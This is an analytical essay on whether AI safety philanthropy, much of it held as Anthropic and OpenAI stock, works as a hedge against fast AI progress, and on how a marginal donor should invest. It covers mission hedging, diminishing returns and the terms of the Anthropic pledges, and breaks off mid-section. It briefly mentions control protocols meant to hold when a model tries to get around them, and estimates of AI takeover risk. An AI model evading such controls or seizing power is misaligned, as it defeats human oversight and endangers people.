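# AI Safety Funders' Stakes in AI Companies and How a Marginal Funder Should Invest

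## What it means for AI safety funding to rise with AI progress

AI safety is work to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or by acting in ways their developers did not intend. Companies and governments fund some of this work, and philanthropists fund much of the rest. A large share of what these philanthropists expect to give in the coming years is held as stock in Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies that build AI. The value of that stock rises and falls with how profitable investors expect AI to be.

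Safety funding that rises with AI progress is arguably a kind of insurance. If AI advances quickly and the danger grows with it, the money to deal with the danger arrives at the same time. Judging whether this funding really works as insurance, and whether one more donor should invest the same way, takes a few ideas from both investment and charity.

### What the money buys and where it comes from

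Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) sorts the work into visibility, safeguards and capacity. Visibility means finding out what AI systems can do. Grants have paid for Cybench, a test of hacking ability that evaluators run on models before release, and for Epoch AI, which publishes data on computing power and trends in AI models. Safeguards include protocols that Redwood Research designs to hold even when a model actively tries to get around them. Capacity mostly means people, such as the early-career researchers whom the MATS program pairs with experienced mentors. Grant sizes vary widely. Coefficient Giving has made grants of more than $100 million, while EA Funds, which runs pooled funds for donors, opened a fund in 2026 for early-stage projects, with grants that will typically be below $150,000. EA Funds has found that a first grant of $25,000 often determines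 whether a pilot project runs.

A few large funders supply most of the money, and several of them own AI shares. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates that Coefficient Giving, known until November 2025 as Open Philanthropy, will give about $1 billion in 2026. That is more than half of the roughly $1.85 billion expected from the thirteen funders in the table (a slight overcount, since some money passes through two of them). Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, who backs the Survival and Flourishing Fund, were early investors in Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The OpenAI Foundation, second in the table, owns a large stake in OpenAI.

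Much more funding may follow. Anthropic (2026) priced its shares at $83 for their stock market debut on November 19, 2026, and its founders and staff have promised a great deal of their stock to charity, though not to AI safety in particular. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) valued the company's charitable fund, its employees' pledges and its match on those pledges at some $156 billion in total, at about $95 a share. Two trading days later, the total had fallen to $144 billion because the share price had dropped to $87.64, though nobody had changed their mind about giving.

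Wealth of this kind can also take a long time to reach a charity. One reason is the lock-up, a period after a stock market listing when existing shareholders may not sell most of their shares. Anthropic's lasts up to 180 days for most holders and up to 365 days for the seven co-founders, though some shares can be released earlier. Many employees cannot sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). Another reason is the donor-advised fund, a charitable account where donors irrevocably give assets and can recommend grants later. In the United States, these accounts have no yearly minimum payout. Anthropic also told investors in its listing documents that the founders' pledge to give away 80% of their equity, which is not part of the $156 billion, is voluntary and revocable. If AI advances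 quickly, wealth that is still locked up or in a donor-advised fund will not be paying for research during that time.

### Mission hedging

The argument for holding shares in an industry one worries about predates the fortunes made in AI. In *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* (2017), Brigitte Roth Tran, then an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, asked how a charitable foundation should treat shares in a firm whose business conflicts with the foundation's mission. Foundations usually either divest, meaning that they sell such shares or never buy them, or keep a "firewall" between investing and grantmaking. Behind the firewall, investment managers seek the best return for the risk, and grantmakers spend it. Roth Tran proposed that some foundations should instead buy more of the objectionable firm than an ordinary investor would.

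A foundation that fights lung cancer might own shares in tobacco companies. If smoking rises, the companies earn more and their shares go up, so the foundation has more money when there are more smokers to reach. If smoking declines, the shares do badly, but the foundation has less left to do. Roth Tran called this mission hedging, which means investing so that a funder has more money in scenarios where the problem it works on is worse and money does more good.

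In the model, a foundation first divides its endowment among assets. A shock then hits the world and changes two things together, the level of the bad activity and the returns on the assets. Finally the foundation spends what it has on reducing the bad activity. Suppose it considers moving a little money from asset k to asset j before the shock. Per dollar of endowment, the benefit of the move is

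Cov(V, r_j − r_k) + E[V] × E[r_j − r_k]

where V is the good that one extra dollar does, r_j and r_k are the two returns, E is the average over possible futures, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. The right-hand term is the ordinary investor's concern: does j earn more than k on average? The left-hand term is the hedge. It is positive when j beats k in the futures where a dollar does more good, and it can justify holding j even if j earns somewhat less.

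The case for hedging depends on V rising as the problem gets worse, and Roth Tran gives two ways this might happen. First, the harm may accelerate. Destroying the last remnant of a species' habitat, for example, does far more damage than destroying the first. Second, the remedy may work in proportion to the problem. An advertising campaign that persuades a fixed fraction of smokers to quit helps more people when there are more smokers. If neither is true, a dollar does the same good however bad the problem is, and there is nothing to hedge. The same reasoning applies even when the firm does nothing wrong. A charity that retrains unemployed workers needs money most in a recession, so it may do best with shares that barely move with the economy.

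Roth Tran calls this "a specific strategy for specific foundations" in the American Economic Association interview *Mission insurance* (2019). A university, with its broad purposes, would have little use for it. Donors may also object to a cancer charity owning tobacco shares, its founders may find the idea unbearable, and buying the shares might help the firm. The last risk looks small for publicly traded shares. In one model that Roth Tran cites, environmentally minded investors would have to account for at least a fifth of all the money in a polluting firm before their absence pushed it to clean up.

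### From oil and tobacco to AI

Hauke Hillebrandt (2018) extended the idea beyond foundations and the usual disreputable industries in *Generalized 'mission hedging'*. Hillebrandt suggested that donors who worry about AI might buy shares in big technology companies and give the profits to organizations that guard against the risks. The paper also includes a worked example about climate change, using invented numbers.

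A climate charity has an endowment of $1 million and spends each year's profit. The world will warm by either 1°C or 4°C, with equal probability. An ordinary diversified portfolio earns $50,000 in both cases. Oil shares earn $10,000 at 1°C, because the world burned less oil than expected, and $60,000 at 4°C. Hillebrandt measures good in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), each equal to one year in full health, and assumes that climate work does ten times as much good per dollar at 4°C as at 1°C.

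| | 1°C of warming | 4°C of warming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit from ordinary portfolio | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Profit from oil shares | $10,000 | $60,000 | $35,000 |
| QALYs per $1,000 spent | 10 | 100 | |
| QALYs with ordinary portfolio | 500 | 5,000 | 2,750 |
| QALYs with oil shares | 100 | 6,000 | 3,050 |

With oil shares, the charity has 30% less money on average but does 11% more good. This result depends on the tenfold difference in how much good a dollar does. With the same profits, the two portfolios tie if a dollar does four times as much good in the hotter world, and below that the charity should not hold the oil shares. A mission hedge usually lowers returns or reduces diversification, and a small difference in need may not make up for that.

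Hillebrandt attached some conditions to the strategy, and two are harder to meet for AI than for oil. The first is that the market is efficient, so other investors would have supplied the capital anyway. That is plausible for shares of a giant listed company but much less so for a startup's first funding, where the investor may bring about what they fear. The second is that money remains useful when things get bad. Share prices and the value of safety work could rise together for a while, but prices could then keep rising after it is too late for the work to matter. Hillebrandt therefore thought the strategy would suit AI best in a "slow takeoff", in which AI grows more powerful over a period long enough for people to earn money from it and spend it.

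### One donor among many

Both arguments assume a charity that acts alone. In Roth Tran's model, no other foundation works on the same problem, and in Hillebrandt's example, $1,000 buys 100 QALYs in the hotter world regardless of what anyone else owns. AI safety differs because its largest funders already hold shares in AI companies.

To see what that can do, put the climate charity among several bigger ones that bought oil shares years ago. In the 4°C world they are all rich at once. They pay for the best projects, and the next $1,000 now buys only 30 QALYs instead of 100. With oil shares, the small charity then averages 950 QALYs; with the ordinary portfolio it averages 1,000. The climate is just as bad as before and oil shares pay just as well, but the hedge has turned into a mistake for this charity, because others have already made it. (If the bigger charities are short of money in the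 1°C world, a dollar there may buy more than 10 QALYs, which tips the balance further.)

The small charity is a marginal funder, meaning a donor or foundation that is deciding where its next dollar should go and is too small to change the field's total funding noticeably. Such a funder needs to consider the field portfolio, which is all the assets whose owners are likely to spend them on AI safety, treated as if one funder held them. Some donors already reason this way about when to give. According to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, Jeff Kaufman, a director at the biosecurity organization SecureBio, reasoned in December 2025 that if a lot of Anthropic money was about to reach the charities he cared about, his own donations would do more good before it arrived than after.

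For most purposes, an investor can compare just two simplified futures, a fast world in which AI advances quickly and a slow world in which it does not. A mission hedger in AI safety holds assets that pay well in the fast world because they think safety money does more good there. Counter-hedging means holding assets that pay relatively well in worlds where the rest of the field is short of money. If the field depends on AI shares for its funding, that is likely to be the slow world or a world in which one particular company has done badly.

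Mission hedging and counter-hedging both aim to have more money in the worlds where money is worth more. *Mission-correlated investing*, an entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, applies that term to any strategy that does this. Its examples include buying into companies that develop risky technologies and investing with low or negative correlation to other altruists.

### Three questions that run together

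The field's AI shares raise three separate questions: whether the field gains when AI as a whole advances, whether it depends too much on one company, and whether an additional donor should copy its holdings. The answers can differ, though people who discuss these shares often treat the questions as one.

Whether AI safety funding rises with AI progress depends on what all the funders' combined investments would be worth if progress were fast compared with if it were slow, and on how much of the difference the funders would give as grants. For this purpose, it doesn't matter which AI companies they own shares in, as long as the shares rise when AI advances.

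AI could advance quickly while Anthropic loses ground to a competitor, leaving an AI safety field heavily invested in Anthropic short of money despite fast AI progress. Canelakes reports that on November 23, 2026, the Nasdaq rose roughly 6% on the news that Jensen Huang was back as chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, while Anthropic's shares fell 1.4%. One day is weak evidence of a lasting pattern, but a holding in Anthropic is plainly not the same as a holding in AI. A funder who sold Anthropic shares and bought a basket of other AI companies would reduce the field's concentration in Anthropic, and could leave its overall bet on AI about as large as before.

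Even if it is excellent for the field that its big funders own AI shares, buying more of them may be wrong for a donor with $2 million to invest and give away later. This donor can't change the field's total funding much whether AI progress is fast or slow, and so should ask where an extra dollar would do the most good given what other funders will have. The better those funders have hedged, the less reason the donor has to add to the hedge.

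"Already hedged" can describe a field that is under-hedged, fully hedged or over-hedged, and each case implies a different investment strategy for one more donor. If the field is under-hedged, its funders are richer when AI progress is fast, but need has grown by more than their money has, so the donor should still lean toward AI shares. If it is fully hedged, an extra dollar does equal good whether progress is fast or slow, and the donor may as well invest like anyone else, for return and risk. If it is over-hedged, funders have so much more money when progress is fast that an extra dollar does more good when progress is slow, which is the argument for counter-hedging. Which case is true depends on how much need and other funders' spending each change between fast and slow progress, and on how quickly extra money does less good as total spending rises.

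All three terms describe how funding is balanced between the worlds, not how much there is in total. An over-hedged field can still be badly short of money in both worlds. A donation would then do a lot of good in either one, and the choice of investment would only affect in which world it does somewhat more.

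## Why the value of one more dollar depends on other funders' wealth

A donor with $2 million to invest and give away later seems to have reason to choose the investment with the highest expected return and ignore the chance of a loss. People are usually careful with their own savings because losing a first home hurts far more than gaining a second one helps. A small donor to a large cause doesn't have this reason to be careful, because $2 million is far too little to use up the good projects, and twice the money pays for twice as many research fellowships.

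In 2013 Paul Christiano, a researcher who later helped pioneer training AI systems from human feedback, pointed out that this reasoning overlooks how people tend to give in proportion to their wealth. Someone who is 50% richer gives roughly 50% more, so when markets rise by 10%, a charitable cause has about 10% more money, whether it has one donor or a million. A small donor can't change that, but their own investments probably rose in the same year.

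Christiano had a general reason to expect this. Two investors whose holdings don't move in step can each reduce their risk, without giving up any average return, by swapping half of what they own. If investors keep making such trades, they all end up with much the same portfolio and get richer and poorer together. A small donor with ordinary shares then has the most to give when the cause already has plenty of money, and the least when it is short. How much this matters depends on how quickly good opportunities run out as the whole cause's funding grows, and hardly at all on the size of the donor's own account.

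Brian Tomasik, writing on the website Reducing Suffering, imagines a charity that prevents 1 unit of suffering with each dollar up to $100 million and 0.9 units with each dollar after that. When the charity has $110 million, one more dollar prevents 0.9 units. If a stock market crash leaves it with $90 million, one more dollar prevents a full unit, or 11% more. Tomasik doubts that the effect is large in practice. Donations do fall in a crash (gifts to Yale fell by 28% in 2008–2009, while the market fell by 38%), but the value of an extra dollar falls more slowly for a charity than for a person as the total grows.

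A dollar does less good when a cause's other funders are also rich, but a high enough return can make up for this. Christiano argued that shares have historically earned so much more than safe assets that they would be the better choice for altruists even if doubling a cause's funding halved the value of the next dollar.

Christiano also saw the appeal of what Roth Tran later called mission hedging, and a limit to it. An altruist gives up little by making the bet, since a small donor doesn't need a balanced portfolio of their own. But if most donors who promote vegetarianism buy shares in McDonald's and the company fails, they all go broke. An extra dollar may then do as much good if McDonald's fails as if it thrives, in which case the next donor has no reason to buy the shares.

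### Adding to a pool that others control

Michael Dickens, who writes about investing for donors, concluded from this that an altruist should invest to move like-minded donors' combined money toward the best overall mix of investments, whereas an ordinary investor looks for the best portfolio to own.

The economist Philip Trammell gives the example of a billionaire who wants to keep 60% of a fortune in shares and 40% in bonds, and splits $1 billion equally among 1,000 managers. If 999 of them follow the plan, the last one should too. That manager would be wrong to put it all in shares because $1 million is a tiny part of the fortune.

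Now suppose the other 999 managers have put everything into shares. The last manager should buy only bonds, which still leaves 99.9% of the fortune in shares. An all-bond portfolio would be absurd for someone saving for retirement, but it can be right for a small part of a badly balanced pool. Dickens noted that, in theory, the manager should also borrow at least a hundred times the account's value to buy assets whose returns aren't correlated with the rest of the fortune. Real investors can't borrow that much, and betting against popular assets usually means giving up some return. A small donor therefore has to weigh higher returns against holding different assets from other donors.

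### When a field is over-hedged

For AI safety, the best mix also depends on where money does the most good. A simple way to combine this with other people's spending is to treat the value of one more dollar in a given world as proportional to

need ÷ (other funders' spending)^γ

Need is how much good a safety dollar would do in that world at a fixed level of total funding. The diminishing returns exponent, γ (gamma), measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as total funding rises. If γ is 0, a dollar does the same good however much other people spend, and the small donor was right to ignore their spending. Doubling other people's spending lowers the value of an extra dollar by 29% if γ is 0.5, by 50% if γ is 1, and by 65% if γ is 1.5.

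What matters for choosing investments is how the fast world compares with the slow world:

value of a dollar in the fast world ÷ value in the slow world = need ratio ÷ (funding ratio)^γ

The need ratio is how many times as much good a safety dollar does in the fast world as in the slow world if total funding is the same in both. The funding ratio is what all other funders spend on safety in the fast world divided by what they spend in the slow world. The field is fully hedged when the funding ratio raised to the power γ equals the need ratio. It is over-hedged when the funding ratio raised to the power γ is larger than the need ratio, because an extra dollar then does more good in the slow world.

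Suppose the need ratio is 2. With γ at 1, the field becomes over-hedged once other funders spend more than twice as much in the fast world. The threshold is four times as much with γ at 0.5, and about 1.6 times as much with γ at 1.5. So two people who agree about what every funder owns and what it will be worth could still disagree about whether the field is over-hedged, because they disagree about how fast good projects run out.

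The funding ratio measures spending, which may change much less than wealth. If funders' shares quadruple in value but their grants stay the same, the funding ratio is 1. The ratio for a given donor also excludes money that would never pay for the kind of work that donor supports.

### A worked example

Suppose the two worlds are equally likely, the need ratio is 2, and γ is 1. A small donor can buy either an AI share or a neutral asset. Each dollar in the AI share becomes $2.00 in the fast world and $0.50 in the slow one, for an average of $1.25. Each dollar in the neutral asset becomes $1.10 in both worlds.

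The good a donor does in each world is the money they have there times the impact of each dollar, according to the EA Forum entry on mission-correlated investing. The table shows the average of this product over the two worlds, with the impact of a dollar in the slow world set to 1.

| Funding ratio | γ | Value of a dollar in the fast world | Good done with AI share | Good done with neutral asset |
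|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.00 | 2.25 | 1.65 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.10 |
| 2.5 | 1 | 0.80 | 1.05 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.76 |

If other funders spend the same amount in both worlds, the AI share is much better than the neutral asset because it pays most in the world where money does the most good. At a funding ratio of 2, the field is fully hedged, and the AI share is better only because it pays more on average. It is still better at 2.5, even though the field is then over-hedged, and the two assets do equal good at 3. If γ is 1.5 instead of 1, the neutral asset does 20% more good than the AI share at a funding ratio of 3.

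Over-hedging alone therefore doesn't settle what a donor should buy, because a large enough payoff in the fast world can make up for it. In Roth Tran's formula, the tie at a funding ratio of 3 comes from two effects that cancel. The AI share's extra return adds 0.125 of value per dollar invested, and the fact that it pays when money is less useful subtracts 0.125.

The example also gives Dickens's rule a specific target. Suppose other funders hold only these two assets and spend everything they are worth. If 52% of their money is in AI shares, the funding ratio is 2 and the field is fully hedged. If 81% is in AI shares, the funding ratio is 3, which is the mix a single funder controlling all the money would choose. A small donor improves the pool by buying AI shares when the field has less than 81% in them, and by buying the neutral asset when the field has more. Between 52% and 81%, the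 field is over-hedged but should still own more AI shares.

That gap exists only because the AI share pays more on average, which depends on the odds. If the fast world had a 40% chance instead of 50%, both assets would pay $1.10 on average, and the donor should switch at a funding ratio of 2, just where over-hedging begins. A donor who thinks the market underrates AI progress has a reason to own AI shares that is unrelated to insurance, and it may outweigh the hedging argument, whichever way that argument points. Dickens's *A preliminary model of mission-correlated investing* also ranks a better return for the risk above mission correlation for effective altruist donors at present.

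### How quickly extra money loses its value

Trammell (2023) agrees with Christiano that donors' fortunes move together, but disagrees with the common view among effective altruists that they should still take far more risk than other people. That view requires a low γ, and he sees little evidence for one. Economists usually estimate that γ is well above 1 for households, and most large foundations invest about as cautiously as households do.

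The best-known estimate of the exponent for charity is much lower, at about 0.375. Staff at Coefficient Giving made it for the global health charities that the evaluator GiveWell recommends, though they were quite unsure of the projections behind it. If the same figure held for AI safety and the need ratio were 2, the field would be over-hedged only if other funders spent more than six times as much in the fast world.

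Trammell objects that this estimate measures the effect of giving those charities more money while nothing else changes. In a boom, governments also have more to spend on malaria and poor families have more to spend on food, so an extra donation does less good than the estimate suggests. Similarly, if AI companies and governments spend more on safety when AI advances quickly, a donor has to count that spending either in the funding ratio or as a reduction in need, because leaving it out makes the field look less hedged than it is.

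A Coefficient Giving researcher replied that γ should be lower for a whole cause than for any project within it. Once the best malaria program has enough money, a funder can move to the next-best region, so the value of the next dollar falls only a little. Trammell accepts this argument, and one of his models suggests that such variety could cut the exponent by more than half. This variety helps a safety funder who can move from technical research to policy or security more than it helps one who is interested in a single line of research.

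The exponent γ may also rise as a field grows. In another of Trammell's models, each unit of spending adds a safeguard that removes the same fraction of the remaining risk. If every $1 billion removes a tenth of it, γ is only about 0.1 when the field spends $1 billion, but it reaches 1 at about $9.5 billion and 2 at about $19 billion. These figures are invented, but the pattern is plausible if the cheapest and most effective precautions come first. A field could then become over-hedged just by getting richer, even if its funding ratio stayed the same. An estimate of γ from years when safety money was scarce may therefore be too low for a period when Anthropic's shareholders start to give on a large scale.

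Trammell's advice to small donors comes close to counter-hedging. Someone who can start a company should be unusually willing to do so, because the risk that any one company fails matters little to a cause with many donors. But startups tend to do badly when the whole market does badly. If a movement gets much of its money from founders, its other donors should hold safer assets to compensate. If that money comes from only a few companies, the other donors should look for assets that do well when those companies' industries do badly.

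Events in 2022 fit this pattern. Cryptocurrencies crashed, and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been one of the movement's largest donors, collapsed. Meta and Asana, the two companies that Dustin Moskovitz co-founded, also lost most of their value. Trammell observed that money in safe bonds would have held its value and done more good afterward. This is true only of bonds that are close to cash, since US government bonds as a whole lost about 13% that year.

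A dollar's value still depends on other funders' wealth, and this dependence matters more when γ is higher, because the field then becomes over-hedged sooner.

### Whether ordinary investment advice already covers this

Jonathan Harris, whose Total Portfolio Project advises altruistic investors, has suggested that the argument may be correct but change very little. A small donor should mind losing money mainly when the major donors are losing it too. If those donors own roughly the whole stock market, the small donor should avoid market risk about as much as someone saving for retirement does, and both end up with the same diversified portfolio.

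This is a good objection for a cause whose big donors own index funds, but it fails when they own something else. Harris allowed that investments tied to technological change could be an exception. Someone with cash who follows ordinary advice buys the whole market, including AI companies in proportion to their size. For an AI safety donor, that could be too much AI if the field is heavily over-hedged, or too little if it is under-hedged. Accounting for other funders' wealth would change less for an Anthropic employee, because ordinary advice against keeping all of one's wealth in one company already favors selling some shares.

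Semiconductor and AI hardware shares lost more than $1 trillion of value in July 2026. Jack Lewars, who advises large donors, warns in *Most donors get risk wrong* (2026) that if AI valuations crash, most of the money behind effective giving will disappear at once. This would happen just when a dollar is worth most, and only donors who diversified would still have money to give.

The warning is convincing for a malaria charity, which has just as many patients to treat after AI shares fall. It is less convincing for AI safety, because shares might crash when AI progress slows down, and the work might then be less urgent. Suppose other funders' spending halves and γ is 1. If the need for safety work falls by a third, an extra dollar does a third more good than before. If the need falls by two thirds, an extra dollar does a third less good, so diversifying has left the donor with more money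 at a time when each dollar does less.

### Whether money does more good when AI advances quickly

The usual case for a need ratio above 1 is that fast progress makes humans more likely to lose control of AI and leaves governments and others less time to notice the problem. But a dollar doesn't always achieve more in a more dangerous world. *Mission correlation, more than just hedging* makes the general point that investors should look at impact per dollar in each world, which can be higher in the better world. Money would then do the most good if it arrived when things were already going well. Investing that way would raise the expected total good, but it would mostly improve good futures and do little for bad ones.

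Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) gives reasons to think this could be true of AI safety funding. It compares worlds in which AI systems can do all AI research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Experienced researchers who can start work today probably have the most influence in the 2027 world. Funders who want to prevent an AI takeover probably have more influence in the 2035 world, because it takes time to start organizations and train people, and it would be hard to find good uses for tens of billions of dollars by the end of 2027. Slower progress might also give funders more time to hire capable AI systems that humans still control.

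The value of a safety dollar also depends on how good a future it protects. Mia Taylor and William MacAskill of Forethought each estimated how good the future would be if humanity avoided an AI takeover. Taylor put it 29% higher in the 2035 world than in the 2027 world, and MacAskill 54% higher, largely because sudden progress makes it easier for a few people to seize power. By these estimates, a dollar would have to reduce takeover risk 1.29 or 1.54 times as much in the 2027 world as in the 2035 world for the need ratio to reach 1, and about 2.6 or 3.1 times as much for it to reach the 2 of the worked example.

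The comparison changes if the slow world is even slower. By Taylor's figures, the future is 50% better in the 2027 world than in the 2045 one, and by MacAskill's the two are about equal, mostly because both expect authoritarian governments to have more influence over AI by 2045. These are rough guesses, and both say they might have ranked the worlds differently on another day. Some of the factors they discuss also belong in the funding ratio. For example, they expect safety donors to be fairly rich in the 2027 world because of their AI shares, which makes an extra dollar worth less there but isn't evidence about need.

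MacAskill has separately argued that large donors should keep most of their money invested until AI can fully replace human workers, when the money could buy far more research. If he is right, a dollar saved until then might do a great deal of good in a fast world. Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* replies that other donors' AI shares will also have grown. In its example, a donor could supply half of this year's philanthropic funding by giving $1 billion now, but waits until the money has grown tenfold. By then, the $100 billion a year of other people's giving that is now tied up in AI shares has also grown tenfold, to $1 trillion, and the donor's $10 billion is 1% of that.

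Manifund assumes that impact is proportional to a donor's share of the total, which is equivalent to setting γ to 1 and holding need constant. The donor's share falls from 50% to 1%, so need would have to rise fiftyfold for waiting to do as much good. The $100 billion a year is a guess, and it is more than fifty times what the main safety funders expect to give in 2026. If other funders gave a tenth of that, the donor's share would still fall to about 9%, and need would have to rise more than fivefold.

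A smaller change in need is enough to reverse the choice between the AI share and the neutral asset. With γ at 1 and a need ratio of 1, the AI share is the better choice only while other funders spend less than 1.5 times as much in the fast world as in the other. If the need ratio is below two thirds, the neutral asset is better even when other funders spend the same in both worlds.

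## What AI safety funders own, from filings and statements

The possible change in the funding ratio between a fast and a slow world depends first on what the other funders own. The evidence on Anthropic is fairly clear because the company had to publish details of its share structure and charitable commitments before it could sell shares to the public. For several other holdings, the only evidence is a spokesman's remark or a donor's own account. Besides the size of each holding, it matters that some owners have already given their shares away, others can still change their minds about giving, and many can't sell yet.

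### Anthropic's share price since the listing

Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 on November 18, 2026, above the $70 to $78 range it had advertised. That price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion on a fully diluted basis, which counts both issued shares and those that employees and others have a right to receive. The shares opened at $111.50 the next day and closed at $97.17. By November 23 they were at $87.64, Canelakes reported.

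They may have fallen a good deal since then. On November 28, Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, put the company's value at $1.76 trillion after the first day of trading and wrote that it had since "slipped closer to a $1 trillion market cap". If that means closer to $1 trillion than to $1.76 trillion, the value would be below $1.38 trillion, or about $76 a share, a drop of at least 13% in three trading days. Such a drop is possible for so volatile a stock, but the phrase is imprecise, and $87.64 is the last firm price.

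The table shows the value of Anthropic's main charitable commitments at the listing price, at that last firm price, and at about $55 a share, which would make the company worth $1 trillion.

| Commitment | Shares | At $55 | At $83 | At $87.64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledge | 1.35 billion | $74 billion | $112 billion | $118 billion |
| Public Benefit Fund | 847 million | $47 billion | $70 billion | $74 billion |
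| Company match for employees' pledges | 550 million | $30 billion | $46 billion | $48 billion |
| Employees' pledges (estimate) | 240 million | $13 billion | $20 billion | $21 billion |

Only part of this money is likely to reach AI safety, so the columns don't add up to a safety budget. The shares total about 3 billion, three times as many as Anthropic sold in its listing, so the owners would probably get much less than the quoted price if they tried to sell quickly.

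*Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity* (Faisal, 2026) puts these commitments at roughly 20% of the company. The share counts in the table give about 17%.

### The founders' pledge

Anthropic's seven co-founders own roughly 1.69 billion shares, about 9% of the company, and have pledged to give away 80% of them. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, valued the pledged shares at $79.4 billion in October, using the price from the last private funding round. At the listing price less than four weeks later, the pledged shares were worth $112 billion, 41% more. The share count may be slightly out of date because the October filing left blank how many shares each founder would sell in the listing.

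The founders' pledge is the largest of Anthropic's commitments and, because it is revocable, the weakest legally. The founders have not settled when they will give, how much at a time or to whom, and they could use charities, private foundations, donor-advised funds or something else. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, set out the pledge in a January 2026 essay on the risks of AI. Sataua reports that Amodei tied it to a duty of people who grow rich from AI to deal with its economic effects, so most of the money may not be for safety research.

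The founders' 365-day lock-up lasts until November 18, 2027, but could end earlier, after the company reports that year's third-quarter results. They can sell some shares after about 180 days, in mid-May 2027.

Anthropic's founders hardly need to keep their shares to stay in control of the company, though founders elsewhere often hold on to shares for that reason. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it had to file before listing, describes a single special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters. The founders own this share through a joint company, and it has no economic value of its own. According to Sataua, each founder keeps a say in how to vote it as long as they retain at least 2% of the ordinary shares they had at the listing. They could therefore give away 98% of their stock and still control most shareholder votes, though a separate trust can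 appoint a majority of the board.

### Employees' pledges and the company match

About half of Anthropic's staff take part in a program that lets them pledge shares to charities of their choice. The company adds three shares for each share pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each share pledged by newer employees.

The size of the match is better documented than the size of the pledges. Faisal reports that Anthropic, according to its filing, set aside more than 550 million shares to match pledges made before September 30, 2026. If every pledge earned the three-for-one match, employees must have pledged about 183 million shares, worth $15 billion at the listing price of $83. If every pledge earned one-for-one, they must have pledged 550 million, worth $46 billion. The news site TechCrunch estimated the pledges at $23 billion, using a price of about $95 a share. That is roughly 240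 million shares, or $20 billion at the listing price. This estimate is right only if about two thirds of the pledged shares qualify for the three-for-one match.

The Associated Press puts the company's staff at 5,300, so $20 billion averages around $7.5 million per participant. The distribution must be very uneven, because people who joined early received far more stock. A fairly small group of early employees probably decides where most of this money goes.

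Anthropic seems to be treating the match as a real cost. Weinberg, in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, found a large non-cash expense for it in the figures the company gave prospective investors. But the employees have not yet delivered the pledged shares, and if one of them never does, the company presumably keeps the matching shares too. If that person is an early employee, charities could lose four times what he or she pledged.

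The 180-day lock-up that covers most holders runs to mid-May 2027 but could end sooner, after Anthropic reports its first-quarter results. Anthropic gives the match in Class N stock, which has no votes. That shouldn't make it harder for a charity to sell, because Class N shares generally convert to ordinary voting shares when an unaffiliated buyer acquires them.

The pledges also don't cover everything the employees might give. They exclude shares that staff have kept, some of which may go to safety work later, and anything former employees own outside the program.

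### The Public Benefit Fund

In October 2026, Anthropic put 846.8 million of its shares into a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. The shares were 5% of the company on a fully diluted basis as of the end of June, and were worth $70 billion at the listing price.

Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) describes the fund as a limited liability company wholly owned by Anthropic, which chose this form over a tax-exempt charity to move more easily between kinds of giving. US law requires a tax-exempt charity to use its assets for charitable purposes, whereas the fund is bound mainly by Anthropic's own promises, including one not to use the shares for lobbying or political donations. Anthropic has not yet published full rules for governing the fund or a timetable for paying money out.

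Unlike the other commitments, the fund can receive more shares as Anthropic's value rises. The board may add another 2% of the company each time its value rises by 50% above a baseline, which TechCrunch reported to be the $83 listing price. The first addition could come at $124.50 a share. At that price, the existing shares would be worth $105 billion and the new ones more than $40 billion, so a 50% rise in the price could more than double the fund's value. Anthropic has announced no matching reduction if the price falls.

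Very little of the fund's $70 billion could end up going to independent safety organizations seeking grants. Anthropic already does its safety research inside the company, and the example it gives for the fund is helping workers whose jobs AI disrupts. It also mentions large gifts to nonprofits and direct payments to groups of people. If the fund were safety money, it would be an unusually strong bet on fast progress, or at least on Anthropic's success.

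### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, had about $167 billion in OpenAI equity and rights to OpenAI shares at the end of 2025. That is more than the Anthropic founders' pledges are worth at the listing price.

Both parts of that figure came from OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. The foundation received about 26% of the company, a stake OpenAI then valued at roughly $130 billion. It also received a warrant, which gives it the right to more shares if OpenAI's share price increases more than tenfold after 15 years.

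The warrant is an even stronger bet on AI than ordinary shares, since it pays nothing unless OpenAI becomes enormously more valuable. But its shares would arrive around 2040, too late to help anyone prepare if AI can do all AI research by the end of 2027, as in the fastest of Forethought's scenarios. Counting the warrant therefore overstates what the foundation could spend on grants over the next few years. The equity matters much more than the warrant for the funding ratio.

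A nonprofit already owns this wealth, so its charitable status doesn't depend on anyone keeping a promise to donate it. The foundation could sell many of its shares without giving up control of OpenAI, because its power to appoint directors doesn't depend on how many shares it keeps. But OpenAI wasn't publicly listed at the end of 2025, so the foundation would have had to find private buyers or wait for the company to arrange a sale. That was harder than selling Anthropic stock would be after a lock-up.

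When OpenAI announced its restructuring, it said the OpenAI Foundation's first $25 billion would go to health and curing diseases as well as to making society more resilient to AI.

### Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna

Moskovitz and Tuna supply most of Coefficient Giving's money, so their holdings matter most to the field's current budget, but those holdings are hard to measure.

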